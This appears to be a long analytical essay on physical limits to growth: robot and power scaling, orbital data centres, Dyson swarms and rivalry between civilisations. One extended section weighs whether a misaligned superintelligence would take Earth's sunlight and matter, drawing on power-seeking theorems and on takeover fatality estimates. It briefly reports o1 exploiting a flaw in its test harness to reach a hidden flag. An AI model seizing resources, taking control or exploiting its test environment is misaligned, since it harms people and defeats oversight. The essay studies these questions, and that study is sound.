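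Production of humanoid robots is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts it at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. Suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, could currently make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Production of all types of robot combined doubles about every three years.

#### Power, materials and heat

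Power limits growth because generating equipment takes energy to build. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* expresses this as an *energy payback time*, the time a power system needs to produce the energy used to build it. An economy cannot double in less than 0.69 times this period, even if nothing else limits its growth. For an economy running on present solar panels, the payback time for electricity is about 1.6 years, so the economy could not double in less than about 13 months. The same model gives a payback time of less than a month for iron and steel.

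Most of the material in a solar panel helps it last for decades. Panels built to last one year could be much lighter, and the same analysis estimates that a system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. With factories and construction delays included, the system could double in about 16 days. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and producing robots and chips might take longer than producing power.

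Materials would limit this design later. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, five times humanity's present power use, though different cells could avoid caesium and seawater contains more iodine. By the analysis's own figures, covering all land with panels would yield 6,000 terawatts and take 3.5 times the world's known copper resources. Copper would therefore run out at about 1,700 terawatts unless engineers found a substitute. This contradicts the claim in the analysis that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land.

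Computer chips might be a tighter limit. In the comments on *AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026), one reader argues that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not expand them fast enough. The post's author replies that chips need only a small share of industrial equipment, so manufacturers could make up for slow construction by starting more factories. This reply is weaker for the first few doublings, when those factories would not yet exist, than for the long run.

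Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit on Earth. If humanoid robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet and each needed 100 watts, there could be about 10¹⁴ of them. Together they would use 10¹⁶ watts, the same as the ceiling for a habitable Earth, although solar power would add less heat than the same amount of power from fuel.

Reaching that number might not take long. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past manufacturing that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling in robots took a year, growing from 100,000 robots to 10¹⁴ would take about six years, with the first three doublings taking three of those years. This calculation extends learning curves from ordinary industries over 30 doublings, so it is only a guess about what might be possible.

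One estimate puts the fastest possible doubling time for self-replicating machines at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in six weeks. A LessWrong reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator. But the animals do not show that machines could double faster while also building a whole economy, and at that speed waste heat would soon slow them down.

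### Data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The company called this a "first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power (FCC, 2026). The satellites would orbit at 500 to 2,000 kilometres and communicate by laser, as Forrester (2026) reports in *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*.

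A million satellites using 100 kilowatts each would be a very small first step. Together they would use 100 gigawatts, about twice as much as all data centres on Earth use now. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times what the satellites would use.

Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, is more detailed. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, carrying Google's own AI chips and linked by laser. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) reports that a laboratory version of the link carried 1.6 trillion bits a second. The same paper proposes a single long satellite instead of a cluster, with neighbouring panels half a metre apart exchanging data through copper cables.

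*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes hanging computers and solar panels along a tether. Each tether would support 2 to 20 megawatts of computing, so matching a one-gigawatt data centre would take at least 50 tethers.

#### Cooling is not the main obstacle

At 300 kelvins, a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 1.1 square kilometres of ideal two-sided radiator. In low orbit, infrared radiation from the Earth could raise this by up to a third. The data centre would also need 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels at 20 percent efficiency, while Wright estimated in 2023 that humanity had put only about 0.1 square kilometres into orbit around the Earth.

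The radiators are therefore large, but no less plausible than the panels. The main difficulty is getting everything into orbit. In principle, putting a kilogram in low orbit takes about 33 megajoules, or roughly 50 cents' worth of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launching it by rocket costs thousands of times more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extrapolate from past price declines that launches may cost $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s.

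#### Launch, radiation and repair

The main argument for orbit is sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost always in sunlight, so it needs little energy storage and no connection to a power grid. SpaceX also expects "little operating or maintenance costs", according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*.

By a rough calculation, free sunlight in orbit would save only about enough on electricity to cover the launch, even at the hoped-for price of $200 per kilogram. Suppose a complete orbital data centre weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt and lasts five years. Launching a gigawatt of capacity would then cost $2 billion. Electricity for the same data centre on the ground, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost $2.2 billion over the five years. At $1,000 per kilogram, the launch would cost nearly five times as much as the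 electricity.

The computers cost far more than either. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* assumes $275,000 for a server that uses about 12 kilowatts, or $23 billion per gigawatt. On Earth, a technician can replace a faulty server in minutes. If a tenth of the servers beyond Earth failed early and nobody could replace them, the loss would equal the cost of five years of electricity.

Radiation makes such failures more likely. Energetic particles can flip bits in memory and gradually damage chips. Google has tested its chips under radiation because it wants them to work for five years in low orbit. Shielding reduces the damage but adds weight. Bargatin and colleagues also had to consider how a tether would move after small meteoroids or debris hit it.

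Debris would become a larger problem with more satellites. The European Space Agency counts 16,910 satellites in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). SpaceX's full plan for one million satellites would multiply that number by about 60. The Nation Thailand's *SpaceX seeks FCC nod* (2026) reports scientists' warnings that the plan could increase the risk of collisions and interfere with astronomy.

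Orbital data centres therefore make most sense where power on the ground is unavailable rather than just expensive. Developers facing years of waiting for a grid connection might pay more for capacity they could use sooner. But satellites would still be built on Earth, so the number in orbit could grow only as fast as factories and rockets allowed. The kind of growth Armstrong and Sandberg describe would begin only when machines in space could make most of their own replacements from local material.

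## Whether a far larger power would leave others their share

Whoever controlled a complete Dyson swarm would have about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses today, and nobody else in the solar system could force that owner to share. Physical limits determine how much the owner could use, but not whether it would leave matter and energy for others. Most writers on this question imagine the owner as a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and assume that nobody has managed to give it human values.

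### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would try to acquire resources, including systems whose goals looked harmless. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, time, space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, because a machine can turn them into extra hardware, backups or protection. Researchers call a goal like acquiring resources, which is useful as a means to many different ends, a *convergent instrumental goal*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build more computers.

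Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model with these assumptions:

- The universe consists of separate regions. The agent can act in each of them, and some actions need resources or produce them.
- The agent gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.
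- The agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly and always chooses a plan with the highest possible total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan for an agent takes resources from a region, such as the one where humans live, if the agent can extract them without a net loss of resources and use them to reach a total score above *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere. Here *u* is the highest total score the agent can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, and Δ*u* is the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's score. Δ*u* is zero if the agent is indifferent to that state.

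The proof compares two plans. A plan that takes nothing scores at most *u* elsewhere, plus the region's best possible score. A plan that takes the resources scores more than *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere, plus at least the region's worst possible score. The region's best and worst scores differ by at most Δ*u*, so taking the resources always gives the higher total.

The theorem is weaker than it might seem, because it counts any action that yields new resources. An agent that put up one solar panel in a desert would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a worse result for humans from a toy example in which each region is a row of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in the humans' region, to which it is indifferent. If the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, every best plan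 burns all the humans' bits or all but one. But if the other regions contained only three zeros, the agent would need to burn only three bits. The result depends on the agent having enough uses for the energy in the humans' region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems have limited knowledge and computing power, and that their model doesn't properly account for other powerful agents. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises a family of such proofs that includes theirs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but might be of limited use for prediction.

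### Goals with limits

Many goals benefit less from each additional unit of energy. The table shows how much the owner of all the Sun's light would lose by giving up the part that falls on the Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. *E* is the power available, and *E*₀ is humanity's present use.

| Value the owner gets from *E* | Meaning | Share of total value lost |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | twice the power is twice as good | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
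| ln(*E*/*E*₀) | every doubling adds the same amount | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 − *E*₀/*E* | value approaches a ceiling | 2.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| constant above a set amount | the owner has enough | 0 |

Diminishing returns make the loss smaller, but an owner with no interest in the Earth would still take the light in the first three cases. Only an owner that already had enough would gain nothing from taking it.

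Even a superintelligence with a local goal could keep finding uses for more resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of one whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed. Guards, spare parts and defences against asteroids could always make failure slightly less likely. Limited goals therefore protect others only if the machine also disregards very small risks.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing systems would be common. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argued that if a company's AI settled in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a more ambitious one to work for it. If an AI had a hundred separate desires, more energy would probably always help satisfy at least one of them.

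His evidence from real systems is a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. When the target computer failed to start, the model found a flaw in the test equipment, started the target itself and obtained the hidden text. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. The commercial argument is stronger, because one expanding system is enough to use up the sunlight unless others stop it.

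### What it costs to spare the Earth's sunlight

Some technological optimists argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. In reply, Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect that he will. Likewise, an AI that left a gap in its swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would have slightly less energy for everything it wanted, and it would accept this loss only if it had some reason to.

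Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that size alone would protect the Earth. He doesn't claim that it rules out every other reason for sparing people.

The light and equipment needed to spare the Earth also depend on how the owner does it. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so the light that reaches the Earth passes through a broad cone. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap wide enough for the whole cone would take up about 14 millionths of the swarm, which is 30,000 times the Earth's share of the light. Collectors further out would have to catch the light that passed through the gap but missed the Earth. Collectors near the Sun also orbit faster than the Earth does, so each would have to turn edge-on as it crossed the cone.

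Sunlight alone would not keep the Earth habitable. A reader of Yudkowsky's post points out that the swarm would also send the Earth about as much energy in infrared radiation as it receives from sunlight. By the heat-balance formula used earlier for waste heat, this would warm the surface by about 70 kelvins. The warming would be less if the upper atmosphere absorbed most of the infrared, but the swarm's owner would still need to shield the Earth or direct the heat elsewhere.

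Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects the living world to freeze once an AI encloses the Sun. That would happen only if the swarm around the Sun sent its heat away from the Earth. Otherwise, a swarm inside the Earth's orbit would replace the sunlight with a similar amount of infrared, and the Earth would be dark but not frozen. Most plants would die either way.

An owner might also take the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which makes it useful for a computer that could use mass as energy. The owner would then have to replace the Earth's sunlight. Supplying the same power from fusion for five billion years would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of hydrogen, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass.

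#### The cost in matter

By sparing the Earth, the owner would give up a far larger share of the solar system's matter than of the Sun's light. The planet has about 3.5 percent of the solar system's solid matter outside the Sun. If the owner wanted as much storage as possible and could use only that matter, leaving the Earth intact would reduce its capacity by 3.5 percent. For a swarm that already caught all the Sun's light, 3.5 percent less panel material would mean about 0.9 percent fewer erasures. That percentage is still about 20 million times the Earth's share of the light.

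The argument that the owner would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth is therefore strongest when light is the limiting resource, or when the owner can also use matter from the Sun and other stars. An owner short of matter would have much more reason to mine the Earth, and would probably do so after using the smaller bodies, which take less energy to dismantle.

### Whether people could pay for their share

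People might not be able to buy their sunlight from a far larger power, even though a country can benefit from trading with another that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns cuts the work one country needs from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation compares trade with no trade, and leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay.

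The sunlight that reaches Earth would be very expensive at a superintelligence's prices. It could power about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ 20-watt computers as efficient as a human brain, or about a million for every person alive. To pay for all of it by working, each person would have to do work worth more to the owner than that of a million such computers.

Keeping people alive without the rest of the Earth would take much less power. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is enough to run only five of the computers per person. Growing food and running shelters would add to this. People might therefore still earn enough through trade to live in artificial habitats long after they could no longer earn enough to keep a whole planet.

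In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Matthew Barnett argues that taking the Earth would also have drawbacks for the AI. It would have to fight people who resisted, break whatever laws and norms existed among other AIs, and show potential partners that it could not be trusted. To deter the AI, these drawbacks would only have to outweigh the gain. He points out that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has little reason to.

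Another participant replies that advanced weapons could kill everyone before they had time to resist, so the AI would lose almost nothing in the fighting. The attack would still damage the AI's reputation if there were other powers whose trust it needed. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent likewise trades only when it gains more from trade than from force.

### Reasons to pay a small price

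The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Soares's essay that once an AI is powerful enough to ignore resistance, what it does with the Earth depends mostly on whether it cares about people at all. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend far more than that on many causes that most people hardly think about. He therefore expects even tiny preferences for or against human survival to outweigh the value of the extra resources.

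Christiano sees many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it, because minds tend to form messy collections of preferences. Yudkowsky concludes from the same messiness that at least one preference would take all the available energy to satisfy. Both could be right, because an AI with an unlimited use for energy might still set aside a billionth of its resources for something else.

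A reader of Yudkowsky's post calculated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky answers that this doesn't help any particular stranger. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible causes. But the AI would be more likely to have some preference about humans than about most other things, because humans would have built it and written much of what it learned from.

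However, that preference might not be kind. Soares thinks that making an AI care slightly about people in the right way is almost as hard as giving it human values in full. People who protect wild animals might also want to change them so that they suffer less, and an AI that liked humans might likewise prefer an altered version of them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that AIs with goals their developers did not intend have taken control. He gives an 85 percent chance that they would have some small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motivation would not be enough, which together imply that small motivations would save people about 70 percent of the time. After allowing for stronger motivations and other factors, he puts the chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity at about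 25 percent. One reader of his notes gives at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even slightly. These are personal guesses, and they differ because of different views about how AIs form values, which calculations of matter and energy can't settle.

Soares also gives a reason unrelated to resources why an AI might kill people. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that several AI guards per person would not use much more energy than the people themselves. Ten guards per person at 100 watts each would use 8 × 10¹² watts in total, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. This argument applies to an AI that has already defeated humanity, but a weaker one that still had to do so might find killing people the easiest way.

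#### Who else might be watching

An AI might spare people because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that aliens it met later might offer such a reward. He considers trade of various kinds a slightly stronger reason than kindness for an AI to keep people alive. The AI might also be in a simulation, where its makers are testing how it treats weaker beings.

If passing such a test were worth everything the AI could get from the Sun, a chance of more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would justify leaving the Earth its sunlight. But a tester might instead reward the AI for using every resource efficiently. The argument works only if the chance of a reward for mercy exceeds the chance of a reward for efficiency by at least that much. This seems reasonable to expect if most civilisations want their own creations to treat them well, but nobody has evidence about what other civilisations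 want.

Soares does not rule out such trades, but he expects them to involve something most people would call death. For example, the AI might sell scans of human brains to aliens, and the copies might not run until billions of years later. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as copies running on computers might take a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth. An AI with a very slight interest in humans might choose the option that takes less.

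### What it costs to wait

The Earth matters most to a growing industry at the start, when it provides nearly all the industry's factories, fuel and metal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares treat heat as the limit on industry on Earth. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible danger to people than a Dyson swarm.

Soares argues that an AI would also burn the living world for fuel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the chemical energy in living matter at roughly 10⁸ joules per square metre of land. The total is about 1.5 × 10²² joules, several times less than the rough figure used earlier for replicators. That would supply humanity for about 25 years at its present rate of energy use, but the Sun radiates as much in about 0.04 milliseconds. The fuel would help only a young industry that was short of energy. Once heat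 became the limit, burning plants would add no capacity, because it would heat the planet as much as getting the same amount of energy from any other fuel.

The AI wouldn't need the Earth's matter for long either, since the asteroid belt has about enough material for a swarm's film. The main cost of keeping the Earth habitable would be delay, because industry there would have to stop growing at about 10¹⁶ watts, while machines on a bare, hot Earth could reach about 10¹⁹ watts. That is a thousandfold difference, or ten doublings, which would have to happen in space instead. If space industry takes longer to double, the delay is

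delay = 10 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

The table applies this to several growth rates from the previous section and to two slower or faster cases for space. The last column shows the share of everything within reach that an AI planning to spread to other galaxies would lose by waiting.

| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | Delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
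| 1 year | 8 months | none | 0 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16 days | 1 month | 5 months | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 16 days | 8 months | 6 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Delay loses a share of the reachable galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones out of reach. A signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach places now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens this distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses 3/(16.5 × 10⁹), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the reachable volume. That is roughly one large galaxy a year if several billion are within reach.

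An AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share by waiting a year, because one year is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the about five billion years for which the Sun will keep shining steadily. Such an AI would lose as much energy by permanently giving the Earth its sunlight as by waiting a little over two years.

The delays in the table do not include the time needed to set up the first factories in space, but starting them early would avoid part of that wait. Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. He thinks keeping people alive without preserving the Earth would take less than a year, and probably less than a month. The AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then let the oceans boil. Judging by the table, the loss from preserving the planet could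 be somewhat more than his limit of a billionth if industry grew much more slowly in space than on Earth.

#### Small shares and large amounts

Even a billionth of everything within reach is an enormous amount, which can outweigh an AI's slight concern for people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that values each star at 1,000 points and counts each human death as a loss of one point. The deaths of 8 billion people would count as much as the loss of 8 million stars, so the AI would give up the solar system to save them. But a galaxy of 100 billion stars would be worth 100 trillion points. If waiting lost it one galaxy a year, the AI would wait less than an hour before it preferred to let everyone die.

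The AI would wait much longer if it set aside a fixed share of its resources for people, however large the total. Greenblatt expects something closer to this, based on how people treat others. He asks whether humans who met aliens on another planet would kill them to turn the planet into computers. If an AI had similar respect for existing beings, it might accept the loss of a galaxy.

An impatient AI would also lose more by delaying. An AI that valued results 1 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose 1 percent of their value by delaying a year, over 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal.

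All these estimates assume that nobody else takes what the AI leaves while it waits. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AI systems, in which moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of the total.

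## How rivals for the same matter and energy might behave

A power that shares a solar system with equals has to consider what they will take if it leaves resources unused. Sandberg expects such competition to drive a civilisation outwards. Members competing for a scarce resource, such as metal, energy or memory, each have a reason to find more of it. The new supply supports new activity, which creates new demand. Information processing then grows exponentially until it reaches the limits of physics and technology "or enters into another regime".

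This holds while new resources are easier to obtain than a rival's and whoever finds them can keep them. It fails if the members can agree to stop. Exponential growth must also end eventually, because even at the speed of light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time. After *t* years, that volume grows by a fraction 3/*t* each year, which is 1 percent after 300 years. If demand grew at 2.14 percent a year, the recent rate for world energy use, it would be growing faster than the reachable volume after only 140 years. The members would then have to use their resources better, stop growing or take from each other.

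### What is worth fighting over around a star

By Wright's fourth-root law, a swarm that already catches all of its light would get only 19 percent more erasures from doubling its mass, so it would gain little by taking matter from a rival. Doubling its light without adding matter would give it 68 percent more.

When light is scarce, rivals have the most reason to compete for orbits close to the star, because panels there shade everything further out. A film surrounding the Sun, close enough to reach 1,000 kelvins, would need only about a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres, so the first party to build it could take all the sunlight.

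The shaded party could run on the inner swarm's waste heat. By Wright's entropy account, an ideal outer swarm at 300 kelvins could still perform 74 percent of the erasures it could with direct sunlight. But it would need over 100 times as much film as the inner swarm, and it would depend for energy on a rival that could point its radiators elsewhere.

Matter is more worth competing for than energy when there are too few panels to catch most of the star's light, or when the computers need a lot of material. The parties would then compete for asteroids and small planets, which take the least energy to dismantle. They might not want the same locations, however. A party short of mass does best close to the star, while Garrett argues that one short of energy does best far from it, where it is cold.

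### Fighting and trading

Suppose two equal parties each hold half of a star's light and half of the panel material, and either could take everything by winning a war. The fourth-root law gives the winner's output if the war destroys part of the material. The last column shows how likely a party would have to be to win in order to gain on average from fighting, assuming that the loser ends up with nothing.

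| Material destroyed | Winner's output compared with before | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 times | 50% |
| half | 1.68 times | 59% |
| nine-tenths | 1.12 times | 89% |
| fifteen-sixteenths | unchanged | 100% |

Equal rivals would therefore lose on average from any war that destroyed material. But a rival confident of winning could accept enormous destruction, because most of the value is in the light, which the war would not destroy.

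The table also treats destroyed panels as gone for good, but in practice much of the matter would remain as scrap. An industry that doubled every eight months, like the Mercury growth loop, could recover from a loss of nine-tenths in a little over two years. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a similar problem with deterrence. He imagines a population of software copies of human brains who willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. If they wiped out a rival in a first strike and its retaliation destroyed 90 percent of them, the survivors could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace the lost copies. The threat of retaliation might therefore not deter them, though it would deter a population of individuals who each feared death.

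Trade can achieve much of what a war would, without the losses. Suppose one party has 90 percent of the light and 10 percent of the matter, and the other has the reverse. Working separately, the first would perform 52 percent of the erasures the whole system could support, and the second 17 percent. If they exchanged power for panels until both had the same mix, the total would rise from 69 to 100 percent. Both could gain, but each would depend on the other's deliveries.

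Rivals around different stars would have much less to trade. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, at least about ten million times the energy needed to refine the same mass of most materials. Large shipments of matter would hardly be worthwhile when the destination has its own, so most trade would probably be in information.

Invasion also looks like a poor use of resources. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader needs, but allows that long-range weapons might still destroy it. A one-kilogram projectile arriving at half the speed of light carries 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, equivalent to more than 3 million tonnes of TNT, so wrecking a colony could be far easier than capturing it.

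*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) adds that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. This would deter an invader who wanted the matter and energy, but not one who wanted to remove a future rival.

### Hanson's race for the frontier

In unclaimed territory, a party can win by arriving first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models settlers who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. Each seed grows into a colony that later sends out its own seeds. The first to land owns the oasis, and nobody can enforce a claim from a distance. Hanson also assumes that colonies have varied goals, act independently and pass their goals on.

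Selection then works as follows:

1. A colony launches *N* seeds, and one in *A* survives the journey, so it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. With 1,000 seeds and a survival rate of 1 in 100, it founds ten.
2. Some colonies leave earlier with fewer seeds, or send their seeds further at greater risk. They found fewer colonies each, but their descendants move ahead.
3. As long as *N*/*A* is above 1 at the front, a slightly faster strategy can still survive and overtake the others.
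4. The process stops when *N*/*A* equals 1. At the front, each colony then spends everything it can on speed, and only one of its seeds survives.

Colonists who prefer to build something lasting are not necessarily destroyed. They fall behind, and others occupy the best oases before them.

In the model, if the risk per kilometre is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving the risk raises survival to one in a million. A colony would therefore use up to a million times as much matter and energy to make each seed that faced half the risk.

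Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Frontier colonists would use whatever supported fast growth and abandon the rest, including most starlight, because large projects would return resources too slowly. He suggests that such a wave of colonists could have passed our region without leaving obvious signs. This part of his argument looks weak if the Mercury growth loop is possible. Building a swarm in 31 years would be quick compared with most journeys between stars, so frontier colonists might collect starlight too.

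#### What could weaken the race

Hanson's result requires many generations of settlers, and in 2008 he assumed that no seed could reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. If a civilisation can convert matter entirely into energy, and it makes a fraction *f* of its material into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at *c*√(1 − *f*²). Using half the material as fuel gives 87 percent of the speed of light.

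At about 96 percent of light speed, a solar system's mass could send roughly 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars within reach. (*Space races* gives a tenth of that amount, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Very fast settlement therefore need not use up most of the resources it reaches, although rivals at the speed limit might still launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success.

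In an open race from the same starting point, the richer party wins because it can send equally heavy probes to every target its rival chooses and give them more energy. The poorer party's best hope is surprise. In Sandberg's example, two parties race to a target 200 light-years away. The richer party starts with 80 percent of a solar system's resources and arrives after 240 years. The poorer party would take 361 years, but can arrive after 214 if it first gathers material from nearby stars. The richer party could have prevented this by taking those stars itself, so competition for distant places also creates competition for nearby matter.

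Settlers with other aims could also copy the fastest strategy and pursue those aims once nowhere was left to settle. The instructions for doing so would add little to a seed's mass. But the settlers would have to keep their goals unchanged for billions of years and then hold their territory.

It is less clear whether the race would reach into settled regions. In a mailing-list exchange in March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that rival regions might concentrate their resources at their borders and leave the interiors largely untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said answering the question would require a model.

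#### What secure property would change

If settlers could own an oasis before reaching it, they would have no reason to race each other there. They could use slower, safer seeds that need far less energy. Reaching 99 percent of the speed of light takes about 1,200 times as much energy per kilogram as reaching 10 percent, for less than ten times the speed.

But even a single owner would have some reason to hurry, because the universe's expansion carries galaxies out of reach. Sandberg reports that probes launched at half the speed of light, without stopping to accelerate again, could reach 1.24 billion parsecs, a range that covers about 2 percent of the volume accessible at light speed. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again would raise that share to 12 percent. Property rights would therefore save the most within a galaxy or a cluster of galaxies, where gravity keeps destinations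 from receding.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A party that already controls its territory might do better to save its energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes this as a reason why nobody has seen alien civilisations. Under its *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, such civilisations have already expanded and are now waiting for the universe to cool.

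The calculation uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. The coldest widely available place to release heat is the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature is now 2.7 kelvins and falls exponentially as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will drop below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, the constant temperature of a faint radiation produced by the expansion itself. A joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could now.

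Few civilisations could get close to that gain, because their own activity would keep them warmer. Even if it used just 1 watt, a sphere as large as a supercluster of galaxies would stay at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvins. Using a fixed store of energy 16 times more slowly only doubles the total number of erasures, because the total grows as the fourth root of the time taken. The table compares the temperatures in three of the paper's cases with the present background.

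| What sets the temperature | Temperature | Erasures per joule compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| Final temperature of the universe | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 10³⁰ times |
| Point at which cooling stops reducing errors | 10⁻⁸ K | 270 million times |
| Using all the energy within 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 360,000 times |

Sandberg and colleagues consider the second case more realistic than the first. The background would reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, but using a supercluster's energy would then take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. The third case allows for protons decaying long before that. The paper gives a total of 10⁸⁰ erasures for it, but the stated power and temperature imply about 2.5 × 10⁹⁰. Even the smallest gain in the table is far larger than any a civilisation could achieve by improving the engines in a swarm.

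#### The reply

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a computer can put its entropy into any object that is not yet in equilibrium, instead of releasing it into the background. The real resource is *negentropy*, the difference between the entropy an object has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of data, whatever the background temperature.

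For example, suppose two blocks each have a heat capacity of 1 joule per kelvin, about that of a gram of rock, and start at 400 and 200 kelvins. An engine running on the heat flow between them can power a machine that erases bits and passes their entropy to the cooler block. If no energy escapes, both blocks end at 300 kelvins and their total entropy rises by ln(300²/(400 × 200)), or 0.118 joules per kelvin, which allows up to 1.2 × 10²² erasures. This limit does not depend on the background temperature, so waiting for the background to cool would not raise it.

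Waiting helps only once the blocks have reached the same temperature, because they can then do more work only by releasing heat to something colder. By the formula in the reply, the blocks could then power 2.2 × 10²⁵ erasures at the present background temperature, and about ten times as many if the background were ten times colder. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to equilibrium, it has no reason to wait.

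Their argument shows that a civilisation can start computing now without losing anything later, but not that waiting has no benefit. In this example, the second step allows nearly 2,000 times as many erasures as the first, even today.

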